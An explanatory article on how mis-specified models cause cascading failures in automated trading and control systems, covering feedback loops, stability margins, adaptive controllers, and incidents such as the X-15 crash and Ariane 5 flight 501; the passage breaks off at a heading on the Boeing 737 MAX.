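# Cascading failures caused by mis-specified models in automated trading and control systems

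## What is a mis-specified model, and when does its failure count as a cascade?

Automated trading and control systems take measurements, choose an action and carry it out, usually without a person approving each step. A trading program may sell a pension fund's shares in thousands of small orders over a day. A controller on a power grid adjusts generators as the voltage drifts, and a flight computer moves an aircraft's control surfaces many times a second. Each system depends on a model, meaning the assumptions, equations or learned function (a rule fitted to data) that it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A model is mis-specified when its form, parameters or assumptions do not match the system it is meant to describe, even if the code runs exactly as written.

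Bank regulators use the word "model" more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits it to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theory. The definition is too narrow for automated trading. A rule that sells a fixed share of each minute's market volume looks like arithmetic, but its designer has assumed that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing fast.

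### Where the model sits

*Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a survey of control engineering, describes how a modern controller works. The controller senses the state of a system, compares it with the desired state, uses a model of how the system responds to compute a correction, and acts. It then senses the state again, and the new measurement includes the effect of its last action. Engineers call this a feedback loop.

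A thermostat, the chapter's simplest example, compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. The radiators keep warming the room after the heating goes off, so a good thermostat switches it off a little early. The size of that head start is its model of the room. If the radiators hold enough heat to warm the room by one more degree, a thermostat set to 20°C should switch the heating off at 19°C. If the owner then fits larger radiators that add two degrees, the thermostat still switches off at 19°C and the room reaches 21°C. The thermostat works as designed but its model is now wrong, and the only harm is a slightly warm room.

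In trading, the counterpart of the stored heat is price impact, the change in price that a trader's own buying or selling causes. A trader who sells a large amount runs out of buyers at the current price and has to sell the rest to buyers who offer less. How far the price moves depends on liquidity, the amount that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

Bayraktar and Munk (2017), in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution*, write such a model out in full. Each trader in their mathematical market predicts the price of the next trade as a sum:

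predicted price = starting price + drift × time + random noise + permanent impact × shares traded so far + ½ × temporary impact × trading speed

Purchases count as positive and sales as negative. The drift represents the pressure other large investors put on the price, and the noise represents everyone else's trading. The two impact terms represent the trader's own effect on the price, one lasting and the other present only during the trading. Some traders do not know the drift in advance, so they estimate it from the price as they trade.

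Suppose a program has sold 10,000 shares and nobody else is pushing the price in either direction. Its model assumes a lasting fall of 1 cent per 1,000 shares, but the true figure is 3 cents. Leaving temporary impact and noise aside, the model predicts a fall of 10 cents and the price falls by 30. The 20-cent difference between the measured and predicted falls is the residual. Because the program's impact figure is fixed beforehand, the formula can only assign the residual to drift or to noise. If the first estimate of the drift was zero, with a variance of 1, then after one unit of time Bayraktar and Munk's updating rule halves the residual and gives a drift of minus 10 cents per unit of time. The program now predicts a falling market, in which the best course is to sell faster. Faster selling lowers the price again, and the program again treats the effect of its own sales as evidence about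 the market.

Bayraktar and Munk define a mini-flash crash as a price that diverges to plus or minus infinity before the trading period ends, a mathematical stand-in for a violent jump. Every trader in their market assigns this event a probability of zero, yet under some parameter values it is almost certain. Under other values, the traders' models are just as wrong in form, but the traders still roughly achieve their goals, which is presumably why wrong models stay in use for so long.

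### Five kinds of mis-specification

A model can fail to match the world in at least five ways:

1. A parameter is wrong. The program above allows for 1 cent of price impact per 1,000 shares when the true figure is 3.
2. The model omits an effect of the system's own actions. A program sets its selling speed by market volume, and its own sales, together with the resales they set off, are part of that volume.
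3. The model treats other actors as passive noise. Bayraktar and Munk's traders represent one another as a steady drift plus random fluctuation, although every one of them is reacting to the same price.
4. The model rests on a wrong assumption about an input or a human. A flight computer takes a single sensor's reading as the true angle of the aircraft, or its designers count on the pilots to diagnose a fault within seconds.
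5. People use the model outside the conditions for which they built it. Engineers carry guidance software over from one rocket to another that flies a different path.

The boundaries between these faults are not sharp, and one program can have several at once, but the distinctions matter because the faults need different remedies. Fresh data can correct a wrong parameter but not an equation that has no term for the other traders, because the model's existing estimates will absorb the error, as the drift did in the example. Learning from data therefore does not by itself make a program safe. In Bayraktar and Munk's market, traders revise their estimates of the drift but never the form of their models, and some crashes happen because they revise too readily.

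Use outside the intended conditions is the hardest problem to find by inspecting the model itself. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if somebody misapplies it. The larger radiators put the thermostat outside the conditions it was meant for.

### Wrong models, faulty code, false data and manipulation

A failure is due to a wrong model, rather than a coding or deployment error, if it would have happened even with every machine running the program its designers intended. By this test, the failure at Knight Capital, once the largest trader in US shares, was almost certainly not due to a wrong model. *The origins of an incident* (McCallum, 2023) recounts how Knight's developers reused a section of old code for a new type of order on the New York Stock Exchange, and how the rollout missed one server, which went on running the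 old code. On 1 August 2012 that server sent out millions of erroneous orders. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) puts the loss at more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Checking that every server carried the same version might have saved the firm, but a better estimate of price impact would not have.

False data is a separate fault, because it can cause a failure even when the code and the model are both sound. In December 2005 a typing mistake in an order from Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, sent the share price of the recruitment agency J-Com down within minutes. Bayraktar and Munk, who cite the case, add that a bug in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's systems contributed, so the failure was not purely one of false data. The remedy for false data is to test inputs before acting on them, for instance by rejecting an order whose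 price is far from the last trade.

In a manipulation, somebody produces the misleading measurement on purpose. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of trading programs built on large language models, uses the term "adversarial flash crash" for a price fall that an attacker causes and that has no basis in the asset's value. Such a fall is dangerous partly because unexplained drops invite panic selling and trigger automatic sales, which feed back into the trading programs. Catching the manipulator requires surveillance and prosecution, but these don't correct a model that is wrong even when nobody is manipulating it.

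Real incidents mix these causes because one often needs another to do harm. Spoofing is placing large orders that the trader means to cancel, to give a false picture of supply and demand. The exchange transmits those orders correctly, and they mislead only a person or program whose mis-specified model treats a displayed order as a real wish to trade. A faulty sensor, likewise, does most damage where the designers assumed it would not fail. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in US share prices, involved both an automated selling program and a spoofer, Navinder Singh Sarao. According to News Anyway's *When Algorithms Collide* (2026), a popular account and not a strong source, investigators never established whether Sarao's orders caused the crash or only worsened the conditions for it.

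Grouping different causes together also makes the statistics hard to interpret. Bayraktar and Munk report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attributes most mini-flash crashes to human error. But "human error" in this literature includes typing mistakes, software bugs and poor risk management, and Bayraktar and Munk also count a trader's wrong estimate of price impact. We therefore can't tell from the SEC's view how many of these crashes began with a wrong model.

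### When a failure is a cascade

A cascade is a failure in which each step makes the next more likely or larger. The overheated room does not qualify, because being one degree too warm does not make it warmer still. Knight Capital is a doubtful case despite the size of its loss. Its orders moved prices for other traders, but the old code would have kept sending orders without those price moves, so the fault mostly repeated itself.

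Specialists define cascading failure differently. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* collects official definitions, including one from European research projects on infrastructure. That definition requires a disruption in one system to break a component in a second, disrupting that system too. The Canadian grid operator AESO requires only an uncontrolled, successive loss of elements, which can happen within a single grid. The distinction is worth keeping because a cascade can grow inside one feedback loop or spread from system to system.

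Whether a disturbance grows in a feedback loop depends on how large each step is compared with the one before. Suppose a price fall of 1 percent triggers automatic sales that lower the price by another 0.5 percent, and every later fall triggers sales in the same proportion. The steps shrink, and the total fall approaches 2 percent. If each step is instead 1.2 times the last, the falls are 1 percent, 1.2 percent, 1.44 percent and so on, and after five rounds they add up to about 7.4 percent and are still growing. The same kind of trigger can therefore cause a minor drop in one market and a crash in another. A model that modestly understates how strongly the price responds can lead to a system in which the falls grow instead of shrinking.

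A failure can spread between systems only if they are connected. Lines on a power grid are connected physically, so when one fails, its current shifts to others, which may overload and fail in turn, sometimes far from the first. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes networks that depend on each other, as a grid and the communications network that controls it might. Failures can pass back and forth between such networks until the damage stops spreading or both collapse, and the combined system may look stable beforehand. In markets, the connection is the price. Competing programs read and respond to the same data, as Min and Borch stress, so one firm's mistaken sale becomes another firm's input.

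Systems can also fail together without one setting off another. In a common-mode failure, supposedly independent parts fail from a shared cause, such as the same wrong assumption. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017) finds that grid components fall into often surprisingly large groups that tend to fail together. If ten controllers with the same faulty setting switch off at the same moment, that is not yet a cascade, but it can start one that backups with the same setting will not stop.

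The faster a failure spreads, the less people can do to stop it. Drawing on 189 interviews with market participants, Min and Borch apply sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to automated markets. Perrow argued that large accidents should be expected where parts interact in ways operators cannot readily follow and where each part's output feeds straight into the next with no slack. The second condition, which he called tight coupling, leaves people little or no time to intervene. Bayraktar and Munk cite a study that counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in stock prices from 2006 through 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds.

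Engineers therefore build protection that acts without waiting for a person. A safety envelope is a stated set of permitted states and actions, such as a maximum order size or a voltage range, that something outside the controller or trading model enforces. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and raises an alarm or triggers an action when the difference, called the residual, grows too large. Perrow was sceptical of such safeguards because they add complexity and can make people overconfident. Min and Borch also warn that a practice that makes one firm more reliable can make the whole market less stable.

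### Incidents in flight, markets and power supply

Each incident below involved a wrong assumption, but investigators and researchers still dispute how much of the harm that assumption explains in some cases. An incident's duration also depends on what one counts. For the Flash Crash, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives 15 minutes, News Anyway about 36, and Min and Borch less than half an hour, with most of the losses in under five minutes.

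| Incident | Wrong assumption | Time the failure took | Scale of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 research aircraft, 1967 | The control surfaces could move as fast as the controller's corrections required | Minutes | Death of the pilot, loss of the aircraft |
| US stock market, October 1987 | Hedging programs could sell into a fall without deepening it | One trading day | Dow Jones index down 22.6 percent |
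| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Horizontal speed would stay within the range of the older Ariane 4 | About 40 seconds | Loss of the rocket and four satellites |
| Quantitative share funds, August 2007 | Other funds would not have to sell the same holdings at the same time | Several days | Heavy losses at many funds |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | High trading volume meant plenty of buyers | 15 to 36 minutes | About $1 trillion in market value, most of it soon recovered |
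| US exchange-traded funds, 24 August 2015 | A fund's price would stay close to the value of the shares it holds | Mainly the first hour of trading | More than 1,000 trading halts |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Power plants would hold the grid's voltage down as planned | Under two minutes | Blackout across the mainland of both countries |

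## How can a wrong model make a single controller unstable?

Whether a wrong model makes a controller unstable depends partly on how strongly the controller acts and how old its measurements are. A loop with a single variable is enough to show both effects.

Suppose a controller holds the voltage at a substation near a target. Let x be the deviation from the target in kilovolts, and let u be the controller's action, in units of some adjustable device. Each unit of action changes the voltage by b kilovolts, so the deviation follows

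x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

The controller's model puts the effect of one unit at b̂, which may differ from the true b. A designer who wants to remove a share a of the deviation at every step sets

u(t) = −a·x(t)/b̂

The controller's gain, meaning how strongly it acts in response to a given deviation, is a/b̂. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x(t+1) = (1 − a·b/b̂)·x(t)

The ratio k = a·b/b̂ is the share of the deviation that the controller actually removes at each step, which may differ from the share the designer intended. Each step therefore multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. The deviation dies out only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0 and 2. If k is negative, the model has the direction of the effect wrong, and every action pushes the voltage further from the target. If k is above 2, every correction overshoots the target by more than the deviation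 it started from.

With b̂ = 2, a true b of 5, a = 1 and a starting deviation of 6, the controller applies −3 units, which by its model should bring the deviation to 0. The voltage instead falls by 15, making the deviation −9. The next two corrections take it to 13.5 and then −20.25. With a = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so the deviation shrinks from 6 to −1.5 to 0.375 despite the same model error. However, the smaller a slows correction when the model is right, leaving half the deviation after one step, when a = 1 would have removed all of it.

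The direction of the error also matters. A controller acts too strongly if it underestimates its own effect, as the share-selling program did when it allowed for only a third of its true price impact. Overestimating the effect only makes a controller slow.

### Acting on an old measurement

Sensors and communication links take time, so a controller often acts on a measurement that is already out of date. If the measurement is one step old, the loop becomes

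x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

In the earlier harmless setting, with a = 0.5 and k = 1.25, suppose a disturbance raises the deviation from 0 to 6. The controller's latest reading is still 0, so it does nothing and the deviation stays at 6. The controller then acts on the first reading of 6, which brings the deviation to −1.5, close to the target. But its next action responds to the second reading of 6 and drives the deviation down to −9. The deviations that follow are −7.1, 4.1, 13.0, 7.9, −8.4 and −18.3, and each swing is at least 40 percent larger than the one before.

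The new limit follows from solutions in which every step multiplies the deviation by a fixed number z, where z² − z + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, the two roots are complex, so the deviation swings back and forth. The product of the roots is k, so the swings change in size by a factor of √k per step and die out only if k is below 1. One step of delay therefore lowers the limit from 2 to 1, and a second step lowers it to about 0.62.

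*Stability*, a textbook chapter on amplifiers from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes the same mechanism. Delays in a high-gain loop lead to overcorrection, and the loop becomes unstable once the overcorrection is larger than the initial error. The swings then grow exponentially until they reach a limit of the equipment, such as how fast the control surfaces could move on the X-15 research aircraft.

### Why the failure looks sudden

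Suppose conditions on the grid change slowly, so that the true b rises while the controller keeps b̂ = 2 and a = 1. The table shows what an initial deviation of 6 becomes after 20 steps when the controller uses up-to-date measurements.

| True b | Multiplier per step | Size of the deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | less than 0.0001 |
| 3.8 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −1 | 6 |
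| 4.2 | −1.1 | 40 |
| 5 | −1.5 | about 20,000 |

As b rises from 2 to almost 4, every disturbance still fades and the controller appears to the operators to be working. A further rise of a few percent then makes the swings grow instead of fade. Before that point, the swings take longer to fade as b rises from 3, but this warning is easy to miss. A swing falls below a tenth of its initial size in 4 steps at b = 3 and in 22 steps at b = 3.8. If the loop is at rest, operators get no warning, because a deviation of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

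### Stability margins

Engineers measure the distance to this threshold using the gain margin and the phase margin. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) defines the gain margin as the smallest change in gain that makes a system unstable, and the phase margin as the smallest extra lag that does so. A change in gain has the same effect whether it comes from the system's response or the controller, so the gain margin also measures how much error in b̂ the system can tolerate.

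If the model is right, the voltage loop with a = 1 has k = 1 and a limit of 2, so its gain margin is 2. The margin is 4 with a = 0.5, and 2 with a = 0.5 and a one-step delay. In the example, the true effect is 2.5 times the modelled one. This exceeds a margin of 2 but not 4, so only the loop with a = 0.5 and no delay remained stable.

Engineers measure lag in degrees, with 360 to a full swing. A correction that arrives half a swing late, at 180 degrees, pushes in the same direction as the deviation. If the critical swing takes six seconds, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows one more second of delay. O'Reilly's textbook *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

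These allowances usually cover one error at a time. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a study of controllers for an aircraft's rolling oscillation, computes its margins by changing one channel while keeping the others as designed. Two errors can together destabilise a loop even when each is within its margin. Other controllers that respond to the same measurements can also destabilise it.

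### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

Some mathematically optimal controllers have good stability margins. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, and it assumes that sensors measure every variable that describes the system's state. According to the wing-rock study, such a regulator stays stable if the true effect of its commands is anything above half the modelled effect, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. The true effect has no upper limit only if the controller measures and acts continuously. The voltage loop acts in steps, and it fails when the true effect is twice the modelled effect, even though it measures its only variable.

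Most real systems have variables that no sensor measures. Engineers usually add a Kalman filter, a program that estimates them by combining noisy measurements with a model's predictions. The combination is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, and it is still optimal if the model is right. But Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

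He proved this with a counterexample that has two state variables and one measurement. Let m be the true effect of the controller's commands divided by the effect in the filter's model. Doyle's loop is unstable whenever m exceeds 1 + 1/(d·f), where d grows with the noise the designer assumes, f grows with the weight the designer puts on deviations, and both are at least 4. Even in the best case, the loop is unstable if the true effect is more than 1/16, or 6.25 percent, above the modelled one. Larger weights reduce this tolerance towards zero. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) finds that a version that acts in steps fails if the effect is 0.07 percent larger or about 2 percent smaller than modelled.

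The filter is the weak point because it uses the model to predict the effect of the controller's commands. If the model gets that effect wrong, the filter's estimates will be wrong, and the controller will act on them.

Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that most LQG controllers are fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed from an estimated model remains stable if the estimate is close enough, and that the loss in performance then grows only with the square of the error. The two results are consistent because the required accuracy differs from system to system, so designers have to check the margins of each design.

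The problem also arises in designs for real systems. MacMillan and McCuller computed optimal controllers for a loop that keeps mirrors aligned at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. All of them had phase margins below 10 degrees, while the usual minimum is 30. Operating conditions at the observatory drift, and a small change in the optics would have been enough to make such a loop unstable.

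### Designing for a range of models

Control theorists responded by shifting their focus from optimality to robustness. In *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Safonov and Fan (1997) call this shift a revolution in thought. In robust control, designers start with a bounded set of possible models and look for one controller that works for all of them.

Suppose tests of the voltage loop have shown only that b lies between 1 and 5. A gain of 1/3 multiplies the deviation by 2/3 if b is 1 and by −2/3 if b is 5, so the deviation shrinks by at least a third per step for any b in that range. Covering the whole range makes the correction slower, since a designer who knew b exactly could remove the deviation in one step.

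The guarantee applies only if the true system is in the set. At b = 6.5, which is outside it, the same controller multiplies the deviation by about −1.17 at each step, so the deviation grows. The set must also cover the kinds of error that actually occur. A range for b does not account for delay, and with measurements one step old this controller is unstable whenever b is above 3.

For larger systems, the standard tool is the small-gain theorem. It guarantees stability if the size of the model error, multiplied by the loop's amplification of it, stays below 1 at every frequency. *Graphical Dominance Analysis for Linear Systems* (2025) describes the permitted errors as a "ball" around the model. Because the ball contains errors of every shape, including delays, a stable loop can fail this condition. For the voltage loop with a = 0.5, the condition permits an error of up to 100 percent in the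 modelled effect. The case of b̂ = 2 and b = 5 has an error of 150 percent, so it fails the condition even though the deviation shrinks by three quarters at each step.

*On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025), a paper on grid-connected power electronics, similarly notes that engineers can check a loop's stability directly when they know both halves of it. The theorem is useful when they don't, and it also lets them specify where the model is least accurate, usually at high frequencies.

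MacMillan and McCuller fixed their mirror controllers in this way. A loop with a low phase margin has a high peak in its amplification, so they minimised the noise while capping that peak. The resulting controllers had acceptable margins and looked much like the ones LIGO's engineers had tuned by hand.

### Controllers that revise their own models

A robust controller tolerates uncertainty about b, while an adaptive controller tries to remove it by adjusting its model or its gain as it runs. In the voltage loop, adaptation works after one action. The first action, −3 units, should have lowered the voltage by 6 kilovolts but lowered it by 15, so each unit must change the voltage by 5 kilovolts. With b̂ corrected to 5, the next action is 1.8 units, which brings the deviation from −9 kilovolts to exactly 0.

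That calculation works because only a parameter was wrong and the equation had the right form. By the end of the 1970s theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs relied on similar assumptions. For one family, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the assumptions as a known delay, an upper bound on the complexity of the system and a known sign for the effect of a command. In the voltage loop, one step of delay halves the limit on k, and a wrong sign makes k negative.

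Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) deliberately violated these assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They simulated a system with a slow response, which the controller's model included, and a much faster, heavily damped response, which the model omitted. Engineers call such omitted responses unmodelled dynamics, and every physical system has some.

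In one simulation, the target swung at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second. At that frequency, the response missing from the model delayed the corrections by half a cycle, and the loop became unstable. The loop stayed stable when the target swung half as fast. A designer can avoid this failure by restricting the targets.

The other failure is harder to avoid because it starts with a disturbance, which the designer does not choose. Rohrs and colleagues held the target constant and added a small periodic disturbance to the output. The output seemed to settle into a slight, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's two adjustable gains drifted until the loop became unstable. This happened at every disturbance frequency they tried.

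The drift comes from the rule for adjusting the gain, which multiplies the error by the measured output and adds up the results. The disturbance is part of both, so the product contains its square, which is never negative. The gain therefore slowly drifts in one direction even though the disturbance averages zero. If the disturbance is half as large, the controller still fails, but it takes four times as long.

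Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these controllers only with a stable backup or some other "safety net". A safety envelope could serve as one, but it needs its own analysis. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) finds that changing the strength of a safety filter's corrections can make a system unstable even while it stays within its limits.

The Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, accepted the simulations but blamed the data. He argued that a controller can determine only one parameter from a constant target, and this one was adjusting two, so disturbances could push the pair along a line of values that fitted equally well. He proposed a target that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both. Where that is impossible, the controller could add small test signals or stop adapting, on the principle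 "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already replied to part of this, saying that varied signals do help but that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small model errors.

The conflict both sides described is real, because a controller that holds the deviation near zero takes almost no action and so produces almost no evidence about b. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this trade-off between probing a system and controlling it to work from 1960.

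They also describe a failure called bursting, in a loop almost identical to the voltage example. During a quiet period, the controller's parameters drift until the multiplier reaches −1 and the output suddenly swings. The swings supply the data that the quiet period lacked, so the controller readjusts and the output settles, but the parameters may then drift again.

### Modified adaptive laws

Later designs restrain the drift in several ways. Some add a term to the adjustment rule that pulls the parameters back. Others use projection, which stops a parameter at the edge of a range the designer chose. A third group keeps the original rule but requires signals that vary enough. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the variation must exceed a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance.

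*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded, for any target and for a class of omitted responses that includes the one in the Rohrs counterexample. A bounded signal can still be far from its target, however. The proof covers systems with a single modelled variable. An extension, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues), handles more variables but assumes that sensors measure all of them. The safe regulators also rely on this assumption, and Doyle's counterexample violates it.

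So these methods also work only if the model's error stays within a limit, which may be tight. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that an earlier general solution, from 1988, tolerates only a negligible amount of unmodelled behaviour when the parameters are very uncertain. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a much wider class of systems, but only while the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. If the model is a neural network, enlarging it may reduce the error but can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model does not necessarily make the controller safer.

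## What happens when a flight control system rests on a wrong assumption?

Engineers flew adaptive controllers more than a decade before theorists proved that any of them were stable. One was on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that a bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

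### How the X-15 set its gain

The X-15 flew from dense air into near-vacuum and back, so the same movement of its tail surfaces could have a strong effect or almost none. Two of the three aircraft used fixed gains. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then tried to hold it there. Thompson and Welsh describe this in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* as deliberately operating with almost no gain margin. In return, the aircraft responded nearly the same way at any speed and height, and its designers didn't need an accurate model of its aerodynamics.

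To detect when the control loop was close to instability, a filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which instability would begin. A circuit lowered the gain if these oscillations were larger than a fixed reference and raised it if they were smaller. The system's model was therefore the assumption that a weak signal from the filter meant the gain could safely be raised.

The assumption could fail in two ways. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some of the same frequency as the oscillation, so they could push the gain too low. A large, slow signal could push it too high by driving the electronics to their limit. Suppose the electronics cannot output more than 8 units, and an oscillation of 1 unit is added to a steady command of 10. The input swings between 9 and 11, but the output stays at 8. The filter detects no oscillation, so the circuit raises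 the gain of a loop that is already unstable.

Neither error mattered on most of the system's 65 flights. The gain often strayed from its intended value without the pilots noticing, and they preferred the adaptive aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. But there had been warnings on two flights when, according to NASA, saturation of this kind briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

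### Flight 3-65

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct Adams's flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc. The resulting electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes and repeatedly drove the gain down. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment, because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

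A low gain would have done little harm in dense air. Above the atmosphere, however, the X-15 steered with small rockets, which the MH-96 switched on and off according to its own gain. A high gain normally meant that the tail surfaces had little air to work on. According to Thompson and Welsh, the system armed the rockets when the average gain reached the 90 percent level and disarmed them at 60 percent. The noise kept the gain low, so the automatic rockets were off for most of the time the aircraft needed them, and no instrument showed Adams this.

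The aircraft's heading drifted to the right. Adams switched to a second stick that fired the rockets directly, but he apparently misread his display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. At 240,000 feet the aircraft was pointing sideways and entered a spin.

During the spin, the gains rose to their maximum because Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation hid the oscillations that would normally have lowered them. A separate circuit, meant to detect a failed gyroscope, disconnected the gyroscope that measured yaw, the turning of the nose from side to side, because the yaw rate had passed 20 degrees per second. The circuit's designers had assumed that a reading above that rate meant the instrument was broken.

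The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in an inverted dive. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces became more effective and the gain should have fallen. Thompson and Welsh conclude that commands from either the pilot or the system kept the gain from falling. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at 26 degrees per second, the fastest they could move. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

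### The pilot's part and the later reanalysis

The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They point instead to his main attitude instrument, which had an everyday mode and a rarely used precision mode. His control movements were consistent with misreading the precision mode as the everyday one. Meanwhile, controllers on the ground kept telling him his heading was good.

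Disorientation may still have contributed to the heading error, but it poorly explains the oscillation, because that began after Adams had recovered from the spin. His more relevant mistake was probably leaving the MH-96 engaged when he changed sticks. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would have prevented the oscillation, though they stress his extreme workload. They judge that the ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

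In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested another explanation of the accident by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, spun and developed the oscillation. They concluded that the failure had changed the aircraft so much that it no longer fit the model used to design the controller, and adjusting the gain was not enough to compensate. A modern adaptive controller, designed to account for the limits of the tail surfaces, completed the same simulated flight safely.

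The simulation shows one way such a crash could happen, but it doesn't establish that Adams's crash happened that way. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings and worked from the radio transcript. The recordings that Thompson and Welsh analysed show electrical noise lowering the gain and disabling the rockets. The noise also disconnected the pitch and roll actuators, but Adams restored them within about five seconds. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did before the oscillation started. Dydek and colleagues' claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe therefore goes well beyond their evidence. In their more cautious journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they examine how the controller and the aircraft might have produced the instability.

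### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from the smaller Ariane 4. Two identical inertial reference units, which work out a rocket's motion from gyroscopes and accelerometers, ran in parallel so that one could take over if the other failed. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units failed within a tenth of a second of each other.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the fault to a routine that aligned the rocket's inertial reference units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped at the last moment, engineers could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The routine served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

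The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such conversions and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

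About 37 seconds after the main engine began its ignition sequence, the value became too large and the conversion failed. The active unit shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup had shut down one data cycle earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, its boosters tore away, and it destroyed itself.

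This is an almost pure common-mode failure. If each unit failed randomly and independently on one flight in 1,000, both would fail on one flight in a million. But both units ran the same software and measured the same motion, so on this trajectory they were almost certain to fail together. A second unit protects against random hardware faults, which the Board found had preoccupied the designers. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense only if the other is likely to be working.

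Testing could have exposed the assumption. According to BTW Media, the specification for the inertial units omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, and tests of the complete control system used simulated outputs instead of the real units. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure in simulation.

The Board attributed the failure to errors in the specification and design of the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the faults lay instead in how the engineers had captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and in how they had designed and sized its computing system. The disagreement affects the remedy, because protecting the conversion would have saved this flight but would not have revealed other Ariane 4 assumptions that might not hold for Ariane 5. Le Lann seems closer to the root of the problem, since the program ran as its designers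 intended but assumed the flight conditions of the older rocket.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

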